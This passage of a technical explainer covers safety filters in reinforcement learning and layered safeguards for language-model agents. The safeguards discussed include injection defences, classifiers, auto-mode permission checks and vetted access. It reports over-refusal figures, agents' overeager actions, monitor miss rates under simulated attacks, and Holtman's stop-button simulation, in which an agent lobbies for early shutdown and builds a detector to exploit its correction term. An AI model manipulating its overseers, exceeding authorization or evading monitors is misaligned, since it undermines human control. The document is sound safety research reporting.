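To test the theorem, Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of robot tasks. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed point without touching any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it gets more reward for driving fast along the edge of a circle, and must again stay inside a wall.

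The car has 72 sensor readings in one task and 40 in the other, far too many for exact reachability analysis. Oh and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to estimate the safety value and to act as the fallback. Their value-based filter relies on the estimate. Their rollout-based filter allows an action if, in simulation, the fallback then stops the car within 100 steps. A stopped car stays safe in these tasks because nothing else moves.

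The filtered agents learned with a common algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC). One baseline was SAC without a filter, where the only deterrent was that a violation ended the episode. The other was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which maximises reward while keeping the expected number of violations within a set limit. The table compares the results over five random seeds, after 100,000 training steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

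| | Goal: violations | Goal: return | Circle: violations | Circle: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | None | Similar to SAC | None | Highest |
| Value-based filter | Some, but fewer than the baselines | Similar to SAC | Some, but fewer than the baselines | Similar to SAC |
| SAC alone | Second most | Similar to the filtered agents | Most | Below the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | Most | Much lower, but caught up with longer training | Second most | Very low, and similar to SAC after longer training |

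A filter can't raise the best achievable return, because an unfiltered agent could choose the same actions. So the unfiltered agents on Circle must have failed to find the best policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that the rollout-based filter sped up learning by keeping the agent from gathering a lot of useless experience with the wall. The effect was smaller on Goal, where the shortest path is often free of obstacles.

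The violation counts cover only the task policy's training. Oh and colleagues had already trained the fallback for 2 million simulated steps, 20 times as many as in the Goal comparison. Designers who want a physical robot to be safe from its first step would need a good simulator to train the fallback. The results also don't test the optimality claim exactly, because neither filter is known to be perfect.

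### Learning the filter and the task separately

In FAITH, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed, the agent learns its filter and its task in the same training run but in separate networks. One network, the safety critic, estimates the worst harm that will follow an action even if the agent does its best to avoid harm afterwards. A backup policy learns to choose the least harmful actions, which the critic needs for its estimates. The filter is a third network, which learns to correct proposals by minimising

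|executed − proposed|² + λ × max(0, Q(s, executed) + δ)

Here Q is the critic's estimate, which is above zero if the agent will violate the safety property, δ is a safety margin and λ is the weight on unsafe actions. The filter therefore changes a proposal as little as it can while keeping the predicted harm below the limit.

The task policy trains with the filter in place and learns only from the task reward, so designers don't have to balance that reward against a safety penalty. In a simulated car test similar to the Circle task, FAITH had no violations, while all four methods Zhang and colleagues compared it with had some.

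They also changed parts of the training to see which mattered. The table gives averages over three seeds for the car and for the point that has to stay between two limits on a line. The ideal controller's return on the point task is −219.

| Training | Line: return | Line: safe runs | Car: return | Car: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAITH | −221 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Task policy not trained through the filter | −230 | 97.5% | 9.0 | 98.4% |
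| New task policy trained through a finished filter | −221 | 99.98% | 18.5 | 100% |
| No practice runs with the backup policy | −222 | 83.9% | 18.2 | 97.7% |

The car lost more than half its return when the task policy did not train through the filter. This is the same kind of loss as in the cart's trip through the aisle. Safety also fell slightly, perhaps because the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which then filled the filter's training data.

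Even when an agent trains with the filter in place, designers still have to decide how much performance the filter should give up. When Zhang and colleagues pushed their humanoid robot towards a protected area, its return was 80 with FAITH and 123 without a filter. With a barrier filter, the return was 116, and the robot stayed out in 84.5 per cent of runs, compared with 85.5 per cent for FAITH. Much of the performance FAITH gave up therefore made the robot little safer, although when the robot did enter the area, it went slightly less deep with FAITH.

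Zhang and colleagues use Oh and colleagues' theorem to show that their method would find the best safe policy if the filter were perfect. They add that this guarantee doesn't cover the controller they run, because its filter is an approximation. The agent isn't safe during training, since the filter is still learning and its training data includes unsafe experience.

### Replacing, projecting or masking unsafe actions

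A perfect filter can replace an unsafe action with any safe one, but the choice affects how the agent learns. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes three methods. Replacement substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the one the agent proposed, such as a random safe action or the fallback. Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one. Masking restricts the agent to safe actions before it chooses.

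Suppose the cart can steer up to 30 degrees either way, but only angles up to 12 degrees are safe in a narrow aisle. The last column shows early training, when the agent still proposes every angle equally often.

| Method | Proposal of 24° becomes | Proposal of 10° becomes | Early in training, the cart steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | Any angle up to 12° either way | 10° | Evenly across the safe range |
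| Replacement by a fallback that steers straight | 0° | 10° | Straight ahead 60% of the time |
| Projection | 12° | 10° | At exactly 12° left or right 60% of the time |
| Masking | 9.6° | 4° | Evenly across the safe range |

Projection gives the agent a lot of experience at the edge of the safe range and less inside it. Krasowski and colleagues also found that an action at the edge often leaves fewer safe actions for the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave the agent with very little choice. Random replacement explores the whole safe range, but makes it harder for the agent to use what it has already learned.

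The masking method in the table shrinks the full range of actions to fit the safe one, so it also changes proposals that were already safe. The agent can still choose any angle up to 12 degrees once it has learned the new scale. But Krasowski and colleagues' formula requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range. If the cart could safely steer 12 degrees left and 20 degrees right, the mask would needlessly limit it to 12 degrees on both sides.

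Masking is simpler when the agent chooses from a short list of actions. If the agent gives an unsafe action a probability of 0.5 and two safe actions 0.3 and 0.2, the mask removes the unsafe action and scales the other two up to 0.6 and 0.4.

Krasowski and colleagues compared random replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor drone. They used five learning algorithms with ten seeds each. None of the filtered agents violated the safety property, while the unfiltered ones still did after they had finished learning. On the quadrotor, the more complex task, random replacement earned the highest average reward and its filter intervened much less often. Krasowski and colleagues warn that this may not hold for harder tasks, and cite a study of energy systems by Ceusters and colleagues in which replacement by a fallback did better than random replacement.

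Designers also have to decide whether the agent should learn from the action it proposed or the one executed after an intervention. Learning from the proposal credits it with the result of a different action. Learning from the executed action assigns credit correctly, but some algorithms assume that all their experience comes from the agent's own choices. In the quadrotor test, learning from the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, which changes actions more. Learning from the proposal, with a small penalty for each intervention, worked best for both methods and beat the average unfiltered agent.

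### Why unsafe proposals continue, and when a penalty helps

Without such a penalty, an agent may keep proposing unsafe actions even after long training with a filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to action aliasing, in which projection turns many different proposals into the same safe action.

Suppose the filter limits the cart to 3.2 metres per second when it is 2 metres from the wall, but the best speed there is 2 metres per second because the load is fragile. Proposals of 3.5, 4 and 5 all become 3.2 and earn the same reward, so an agent that lowers its proposal from 5 to 4.9 gets no signal that it should go slower. In theory, the agent could still find the best policy, but many algorithms improve by small steps and need a difference in reward to determine the direction of each step.

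Some designers try to solve this by calculating exactly how the executed action depends on the proposal and using the result in training. Markgraf and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the best achievable value, but it can make learning worse. In the cart example, the executed speed is the same for all proposals between 3.2 and 5, so the exact calculation doesn't give the agent a direction in which to change its proposal either. An agent that treats the filter as part of the world has to estimate the rewards, and errors in the estimate can by chance move its proposals in the right direction. With TD3, an algorithm that learns one definite action for each state, the return on a quadrotor task was −66 with the exact calculation and −49 without it.

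A penalty restores the missing difference. Markgraf and colleagues subtract this amount from the reward at every intervention:

w × |proposed − executed|²

With w at 1, the cart loses 3.24 for proposing 5 metres per second and 0.64 for proposing 4, so it loses less by proposing speeds closer to the safe range. The table shows how this penalty affected agents that were trained with TD3 and treated the filter as part of their environment. Each cell gives the average return, with the average number of interventions in brackets.

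| Task | No penalty | w = 0.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a quadrotor | −49.4 (194) | −43.8 (64) | −42.8 (46) |
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 (0.01) | −29.3 (0) | −45.5 (0) |
| Reaching a goal past obstacles | −34.2 (84) | −32.7 (80) | −48.1 (97) |
| Running a battery and a heat pump | −16.1 (17) | −20.0 (0.4) | −20.9 (0) |

The penalty helped the quadrotor, whose filter had been intervening constantly. On the pendulum, where the filter almost never intervened, it only made the agent worse. In the obstacle task, the best safe path runs close to the obstacles, and a large penalty lowered the return and increased interventions. For the battery and heat pump, the penalty nearly eliminated interventions but reduced the return, so a low intervention count doesn't show that an agent has kept its flexibility.

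In principle, the penalty need not reduce the return, because the best safe policy could propose only safe actions and never incur it. But a learning agent adds random variation to its actions, and near the edge of the safe set, some of these will be unsafe. To avoid the penalty, the agent may learn to stay further from the edge than safety requires.

The right penalty also depends on the algorithm. With A2C, which samples actions from a learned distribution, the pendulum agent's return was −177 without a penalty, and the filter intervened 170 times on average. A penalty weight of 0.5 improved the return to −25 and cut average interventions to less than one. At a weight of 2, the return fell to −156. Designers should therefore try several weights and compare the task returns, leaving the penalty itself out of the calculation.

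The exact calculation becomes more useful when designers combine it with a penalty. Markgraf and colleagues tested two ways to do this with TD3, and in every task at least one matched or beat an ordinary penalty. In the obstacle task, the best return improved from −32.7 to −26.1. But training took about 3.5 to 12.5 times as long.

### Removing or changing the filter

The theorem covers only a policy that runs with the filter it trained with. Near a wall, proposing full speed and proposing to brake can have the same result with the filter on, so the agent may learn either. If it learned to propose full speed, it will crash when designers remove the filter.

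The number of interventions after training gives a rough measure of this dependence. The quadrotor agent trained without a penalty triggered the filter 194 times on average, so removing the filter would expose it to danger almost immediately. With the largest penalty, it still triggered the filter 46 times. The TD3 pendulum agent hardly ever triggered it, even without a penalty, but a low count reflects only the situations in the test.

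Masking can create an even stronger dependence, because it changes what the agent's actions do. The cart learned to propose 24 degrees in the narrow aisle, where the mask turned that into 9.6 degrees. Without the mask, it would get the full 24. When the mask instead removes unsafe actions from a short list, the agent never tries them, so it can't learn from experience that they are bad.

Switching filters after training can also cause problems, even if both filters are perfect. An agent trained with projection may propose full speed near the wall and rely on the filter to reduce that to the fastest safe speed. If the new filter brakes fully instead, the cart stays safe but takes longer.

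Zhang and colleagues kept the trained task policy and safety critic, but replaced the filter network with a search through 1,025 random actions for the closest one that the critic rated as safe. In the line task, the results hardly changed. In the car task, the return fell only from 19.2 to 18.8, but the share of safe runs fell from 100 to 96.9 per cent. Both filters used the same estimate of harm, so keeping that estimate doesn't guarantee that a policy will remain safe with a new filter.

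Keeping the filter and changing the agent is easier. Zhang and colleagues trained a new task policy through a finished filter, and it did almost as well as the original. Oh and colleagues point out that designers can use one filter for any number of tasks, as long as the robot, its surroundings and the definition of failure stay the same.

Dependence on the filter matters even if nobody plans to remove it, because it can fail. Suppose the filter fails at random in one step out of 10,000. An agent that proposes an unsafe action in half of its steps will carry one out about once in 20,000 steps. If it proposes one in only 1% of its steps, it will carry one out about once in a million. An intervention penalty that trains the agent to avoid unsafe proposals can therefore add a second layer of protection, as long as the agent's mistakes and the filter's failures don't tend to occur together.

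## Reducing needless blocks and interruptions in language-model agents

A cart's safety filter can calculate whether the brakes will stop the cart in time. No similar calculation separates safe emails, payments and shell commands from unsafe ones, so developers put several imperfect safety layers around a language-model agent. Each layer needlessly blocks some actions, and these blocks add up over a long task.

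### What each layer guarantees

Suppose the car factory uses a language-model agent to pay suppliers, answer emails and maintain its software. One safety layer might be a classifier, a model that scores the text going in or coming out and blocks an exchange if the score is too high. Its guarantee is statistical, based on the share of harmful exchanges it catches in a test. It also blocks harmless exchanges that look harmful, such as a question about the toxicity of a paint solvent.

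Rules on tool calls are exact. A rule that allows payments only to listed accounts holds for every payment made through that tool, but it also blocks the first payment to a new supplier. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls such rules coarse because they can't account for context. It adds that rules on single actions give no strong guarantee about where information ends up after several steps.

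A sandbox is a closed environment in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses that a program can reach. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns that an agent inside a sandbox can still change any project files it has permission to write, and that any permitted network connection can leak data. A sandbox also blocks some harmless work, such as a software test that needs a file from a server the sandbox doesn't allow.

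Human approval of an agent's action doesn't guarantee that anyone checked it carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. The company also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers might have been more careful with their own projects, but the decline within a session suggests that frequent interruptions reduce safety as well as speed.

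### How needless blocks add up

If a layer needlessly blocks a share p of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, the chance that a task of n harmless steps runs without interruption is (1 − p)ⁿ. With three such layers, the chance is (1 − p)³ⁿ.

| Needless blocks per step | 100-step tasks uninterrupted, one layer | 100-step tasks uninterrupted, three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 5% |
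| 0.4% | 67% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.05% | 95% | 86% |

In practice, classifiers' errors tend to cluster. If three classifiers all react to the word "poison" in a pest-control invoice, they block the same steps, so together they interrupt hardly more tasks than one would. But the clerk who handles pest control is interrupted almost every time, which doesn't show in an average over all users.

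A block does less damage if the agent can recover from it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which the agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the boundary. If each layer blocks 1 per cent of steps and the agent finds another route nine times out of ten, each layer would permanently block only 0.1 per cent of steps. With one layer, 90 per cent of 100-step tasks would finish without help, and with three layers 74 per cent would. Each layer would add about one retry per task.

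Each retry also gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake, so Claude Code limits retries. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the run. If errors are independent and occur in 0.4 per cent of checks, an agent would take about 5,000 checked actions to reach 20 needless blocks. An agent whose whole task resembles forbidden work would reach the limit much sooner, because its alternative approaches would look suspicious too.

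### Measuring what a layer takes away

An evaluator can measure a safety layer's side effects by running the same harmless tasks with and without it. The main measures are the share of tasks completed, needless refusals, delay, compute used and the number of approvals requested.

A safety layer that reduces a model's usefulness more isn't necessarily safer. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares defences against prompts that try to make a model ignore its restrictions. One defence with 86 million parameters reduced successful attacks by 54 per cent and usefulness by 0.8 per cent. Another, with 7 billion parameters, reduced successful attacks by only 19 per cent but reduced usefulness by 8.9 per cent.

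Developers can also accept one drawback to avoid another. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI sometimes runs its slower, reasoning-based check in parallel with the model to keep delays short. But a check that finishes after an action can't prevent it. OpenAI also monitors all tool use by outside users of its GPT-6 Astra model for signs of misaligned behaviour, and acknowledges that this takes significant computing power.

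AgentDojo is a common test for agents, made up of simulated tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. Some of the emails, files and web pages in these tasks contain prompt injections, instructions that an attacker has planted to redirect the agent. AgentDojo measures how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), an agent based on the older GPT-4o model completed 60.9 per cent of tasks while under attack. Adding an injection detector cut this to 32.0 per cent. Repeating the user's request in the prompt raised it to 69.9 per cent, presumably because the agent was distracted less often. The paper also shows that some injections overwrite information the agent needs, such as the bill it's supposed to pay. No agent could complete such a task, so a low score under attack doesn't always mean that a safety layer is blocking too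 much, and evaluators also need to test the agent without attacks.

Completion rates also depend on how much human help the agent gets. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts human approvals. TCR@k is the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k approvals each. Suppose an agent completes eight of ten tasks: three without approval, three with one approval each and two with four each. Its TCR@0 is 30 per cent, its TCR@1 is 60 per cent and its TCR@4 is 80 per cent. It needs 3 + 8 = 11 approvals in total.

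Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared protected agents that received no approvals with unprotected agents that, in effect, had unlimited approvals. In practice, developers make unprotected agents ask before every action with serious consequences, so the comparison exaggerated how much agents lose by being protected.

### Restricting only risky flows of data

Much of an agent's work uses untrusted text harmlessly. The factory agent has to read an invoice from outside to find the amount, but the invoice shouldn't determine who gets the money. A layer that records where each piece of data came from can let the agent read the amount while preventing the invoice from determining the recipient.

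*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the three parts of CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues developed in 2025. One language model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads untrusted data but can't use tools. An ordinary software interpreter carries out the plan, tracks the source of every value and checks the security rules before each tool call.

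If the user asks the agent to pay today's invoice from a known supplier, the first model writes a plan to find the invoice, read the amount and pay the supplier's registered account. The second model extracts the amount. Text in the invoice cannot add a step to the plan, and a rule can require the account number to come from a trusted source.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss of completed tasks from defences of this kind at up to 30 per cent. Part of the disagreement may come from the unequal comparison they criticise. But some of the loss is real, because CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the agent later reads, so CaMeL can't handle a request such as "do everything on the list in this email".

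FIDES, a related design from Microsoft, gives the agent more choice. Untrusted text stays hidden in variables, but the agent may open one if it needs to. From then on, the system treats everything the agent decides as untrusted and asks the user to approve any action that requires a trusted decision. If the email lists ten such actions, the user has to approve all ten.

Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, lets the user endorse the email once instead. The agent can then do all ten jobs without asking again. Prudentia also gives the agent the security rules to use when planning, so the agent can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily. The table shows the developers' own results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

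| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Same agent with data tracking | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With the o4-mini model, Prudentia required 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but total completion was slightly lower, at 73.2 per cent compared with 75.7. The approval count includes only completed tasks, so it can also fall when an agent fails more often.

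For AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that no attack succeeds if the labels and rules are correct and a person stops any bad action that comes up for approval. An endorsement relies even more on that person, who has to judge the whole email at once. The researchers did measure attacks in WASP, a separate test in which agents posted comments and upvoted posts on simulated websites. Between 14.6 and 61.1 per cent of attacks diverted the unprotected agent, depending on the model and site, and none diverted Prudentia. Prudentia asked for no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent. However, these tasks never required the agent to act on what it read, so they suit this kind of layer unusually well.

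Data tracking causes needless blocks when it labels a text with restrictions from documents the agent didn't use. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a factory's budget, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read its work schedule. The usual rule allows only Ben and Chloe to receive a text based on both. If the agent opens both documents but uses only the schedule, the rule still blocks Dev from receiving the result.

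*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested this problem with 140 harmless cases in which the tracked data never reached the later action. FIDES raised false alarms in 94 of them, and NeuroTaint, the paper's own tracker, in one. NeuroTaint also found 37 of 40 cases of indirect influence, compared with 17 for FIDES. But when harmless sources covered overlapping topics, NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 cases and FIDES in nine. NeuroTaint therefore lets much more harmless work proceed than FIDES does, though not for every kind of task.

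In Odersky and colleagues' system, the agent writes a short program instead of calling tools one by one, and a compiler rejects the program before it runs if it could send protected data somewhere it shouldn't go. The agent can then rewrite the program without having to undo anything. The program can still compute with protected data. In their example, the agent compares confidential contracts and has a language model without tools summarise the differences, but never sees the contents itself. They report that the checks reliably prevented leaks and that agents lost no significant task performance.

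Rules about what an agent may delegate can reach a similar result. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), no attack on AgentDojo succeeded against either the paper's system or an earlier one, Progent. Under attack, agents scored 86.7 per cent for usefulness on office tasks with the paper's system and 88.5 per cent with Progent. On banking tasks, they scored 58.8 and 59.7 per cent. In a broader test, the paper's system reduced usefulness by 8.6 percentage points, even with a simulated person to approve doubtful actions.

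The loss is much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write every branch in advance, including what to do if a cookie banner appears. The average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo.

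On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the protected agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19 per cent, perhaps because the detailed plans helped them. The design guarantees that only actions in the plan can run, but the agent may still misread the screen while following it. Developers who need a guarantee that a screen-based agent runs only planned actions would currently have to give up much of its ability.

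### Replacing repeated approvals with a fixed boundary

A sandbox can remove the need for many approvals without anyone having to judge individual actions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced sandboxing for Claude Code, in which the user sets the boundary once and the agent works freely inside it. Anthropic says this reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in its internal use.

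The 84 per cent figure measures convenience, while the company's safety case depends on the boundary itself. But fewer prompts could help people review the remaining ones more carefully. Anthropic's testers caught more dangerous commands early in a session than after 50 prompts, though nobody in that study tested whether a sandbox helps people stay attentive.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but Anthropic notes that the agent's file tools and connections to other software run outside it. Putting the whole program in a container or virtual machine restricts these too, but the user then has to configure access for more of the work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs because of failures at the edges of these boundaries and along network routes it had allowed.

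Every exception a user adds lets the agent do some harmless work that was blocked, but also weakens the boundary a little. If the factory agent needs packages from one server, allowing only that server weakens the boundary much less than allowing the whole internet.

### Checking twice before blocking

A classifier that reasons carefully makes fewer mistakes but takes too much compute to run on everything. Two-stage systems run a lightweight check on all traffic and a better one on what it flags. The first stage can then flag traffic readily without causing many refusals, because a flag only leads to a second check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to object detection in 2001, when a simple first layer quickly discarded most parts of an image.

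*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic, designed to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the first classifier costs a third as much to run as the second and passes 10 per cent of traffic to it, the two together cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the second classifier on all traffic.

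The final version uses even less compute. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe averages its score over neighbouring pieces of text, so a single suspicious word doesn't trigger it. It passed 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage.

The table shows the company's own figures. A serious weakness is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

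| System | Computing cost compared with the older system | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system with separate input and output checks | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

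Anthropic's original system refused an extra 0.38 per cent of requests, and Anthropic reports that it needed 23.7 per cent more computation, compared with about 1 per cent more for the new system. In the table for the new comparison, the older design refuses 0.073 per cent and the new system 0.05 per cent, a much smaller drop than the one from 0.38 per cent. On those figures, the main gains are in computation and safety. The final version refuses slightly more than the two classifiers in sequence.

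Even a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent can be a serious problem for a few people. If all these refusals fell on the one request in 200 that concerns biology, 10 per cent of biology requests would be refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Designers should therefore measure refusals among the people most likely to be refused, as well as across all traffic.

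Claude Code's auto mode applies the same idea to actions. It lets through file reads and edits inside the project, and sends commands, web requests and other riskier actions to a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, and the second reasons about anything the first flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on its own data.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
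| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data leaks missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An agent's action is overeager when it goes further than the user authorised, such as deleting shared files to tidy a project. The second stage restores most of the harmless work that the first stage blocked, but it also lets through dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully.

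Few people seem to do so. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* also says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

Results from outside tests are mixed. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, worked with Anthropic to test the classifier on simulated attacks, and improvements made during the project reduced the miss rate from 12 to 7 per cent. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, found that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic's newest models resisted all but 0.09 per cent of attempts even without auto mode's checks, so this result is weak evidence of what auto mode adds. In the same tests, the effect was clearer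 in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, where an automatic review reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0 to 5.8 per cent.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports far worse figures from researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. Their 128 scenarios varied how precisely the user had described the job and how much damage a mistake could do. Of 253 actions, auto mode blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (19.8 per cent) and missed 115 of 142 dangerous ones (81.0 per cent). These scenarios deliberately concentrate on difficult cases, and Anthropic's 10,000 actions were mostly routine, so neither result is a good forecast for every user. Both error rates are likely to be higher where instructions are vague.

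More information can reduce both kinds of error. In Anthropic's tests, a classifier that received only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Giving it the user's messages as well solved this. Anthropic also lets organisations name the code repositories and internet domains they trust, so the classifier stops blocking routine internal work. For the factory agent, saving a report to the company's storage would no longer look like a leak. The list has to be accurate, because a trusted destination gets less protection than an unknown one.

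### Partial answers and a second model

A model can answer part of a request instead of refusing all of it. Suppose a factory engineer asks how a flaw in the network software works, how to detect an attack and how to write one. The model could leave out how to write the attack but explain the flaw and the detection method, so that the engineer could protect the factory.

An evaluator who counted only refusals would record this as a complete success, even if the engineer needed the missing part for an authorised test. It's better to check whether people can finish their work with the partial answer, and whether that answer would help an attacker, because two parts that look harmless could still be useful together.

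Another option is to pass the whole request to a less capable model. When Anthropic's safeguards flag a request to Claude Fable 5 on certain topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says this happens in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and acknowledges that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests.

Suppose the stronger model completes 90 per cent of tasks, the weaker one completes 80 per cent, and the safeguards flag 5 per cent of tasks. If the system refused the flagged tasks, it would complete 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 per cent overall. If it passed them to the weaker model instead, it would complete 85.5 + 0.05 × 80 = 89.5 per cent, recovering 4 of the 4.5 percentage points that refusals would have lost.

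Specialists in some fields, however, rarely get their answers from the model they chose. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, to expect high fallback rates on cybersecurity tasks, even routine ones. The older model also answers many questions about virology and other sensitive areas of biology.

This method is safe only if the second model can't give the dangerous help or has adequate safeguards of its own. The 5 per cent figure doesn't measure that. Developers would have to test the second model on the requests that the first model's safeguards are meant to stop, and repeat the test whenever they replaced the second model with a stronger one.

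### Fewer restrictions for vetted users

Some needless blocks would remain even with a perfect reading of the text, because a security tester and a thief can send the same request for a working attack. To treat them differently, a developer needs to know who is asking.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models. OpenAI offers them less restricted models through a programme called Daybreak. When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September, Fortune (2026) reported that the ordinary version refuses "advanced cybersecurity tasks".

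As its models become more capable, OpenAI gives fewer people access to versions that refuse less. It planned to give Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first, then to members of Daybreak Blue. Its access table from late 2026 reserves the version of Astra that refuses less for Daybreak Red, the more restricted level. A Blue member can use that version only within an organisation approved for Red. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue membership is enough.

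Removing refusals can restore a lot of ability without a new model. In one of OpenAI's security tests, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version specialised for security work, when both were limited to 300 turns. The gap narrowed at 600 turns. The test measures usefulness to approved experts, but not how reliably OpenAI keeps everyone else out.

Approved users still face limits under OpenAI's rules for trusted access to its cybersecurity models. OpenAI refuses some requests, forbids resale to outsiders and allows work only on systems that users own or have permission to test. The guarantee therefore depends partly on checking applicants properly and partly on their organisations controlling who uses the accounts. For Astra, OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop apparently unauthorised activity.

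Anthropic makes a similar distinction by releasing one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 1 September 2026). Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. In the previous generation, Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

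Because the two forms share one model, an approved defender regains the full ability that Fable's safeguards withhold. A student, small firm or independent researcher with the same harmless task may still lack it if they can't get approval. Developers can reduce this loss by widening access, but each additional group makes the guarantee depend on more people and accounts.

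## Checking that the guarantee survived the compensation

A change that restores an ability counts as a compensation only if the safety property still holds afterwards. For the factory agent, people can start by rereading the proof, because that takes little effort, and test on physical equipment last. Action filters and language-model guards rarely come with a proof, so the evidence has to come from measurements.

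### Whether the proof still applies

The proof of S1 holds for every payload, so adding a penalty to the payload doesn't require a new proof as long as the result is still a payload. Holtman defines a payload as a function of only x and x′, the rest of the world before and after a step. For infinite runs, the proof also requires rewards to be bounded. R_PM meets both requirements, but a penalty that lapsed as soon as a new payload arrived would fail the first, because it would have to depend on the terminal signals.

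Any change to the balancing term needs a new proof, because the existing proof assumes that the term is the same for every action and equals the full difference between the two values. A term scaled to 90 per cent meets only the first condition, which is why the agent began to lobby.

A proof also doesn't help if its conditions fail. Holtman found an example while working on the stop-button design, where his proof assumed that nothing in the world reacts to which reward function the agent's core holds. He simulated an agent that could break this condition by building a device to cut electric car production whenever it detected S, the reward function that applies after the button is pressed, in the core. The agent built the device at every level of lobbying power he reports.

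The detector benefits the agent because of the correction function, V(N, Nx) − V(S, Sx). The agent calculates the second value by imagining a factory whose core holds only S, where the detector would go off. The real core holds the combined reward function, so the real detector doesn't go off. If electric production is worth 100 and the detector lowers the imagined value to 40, the agent gains 60 when people press the button. In the simulation, it therefore lobbied for them to press it sooner. This agent already had the flexibility penalty g_c, but with a threshold of 5, the penalty still lets it lower the imagined value by as much as 95.

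Holtman fixed the design by computing both imagined futures with the real reward function still in the core, so that no detector could distinguish them from reality.

### New motives, and who gets in the way

A penalty can leave S1 intact and still give the agent a reason to do something people don't want. With a flexibility penalty, the main case is when people decide to get rid of the equipment the penalty protects.

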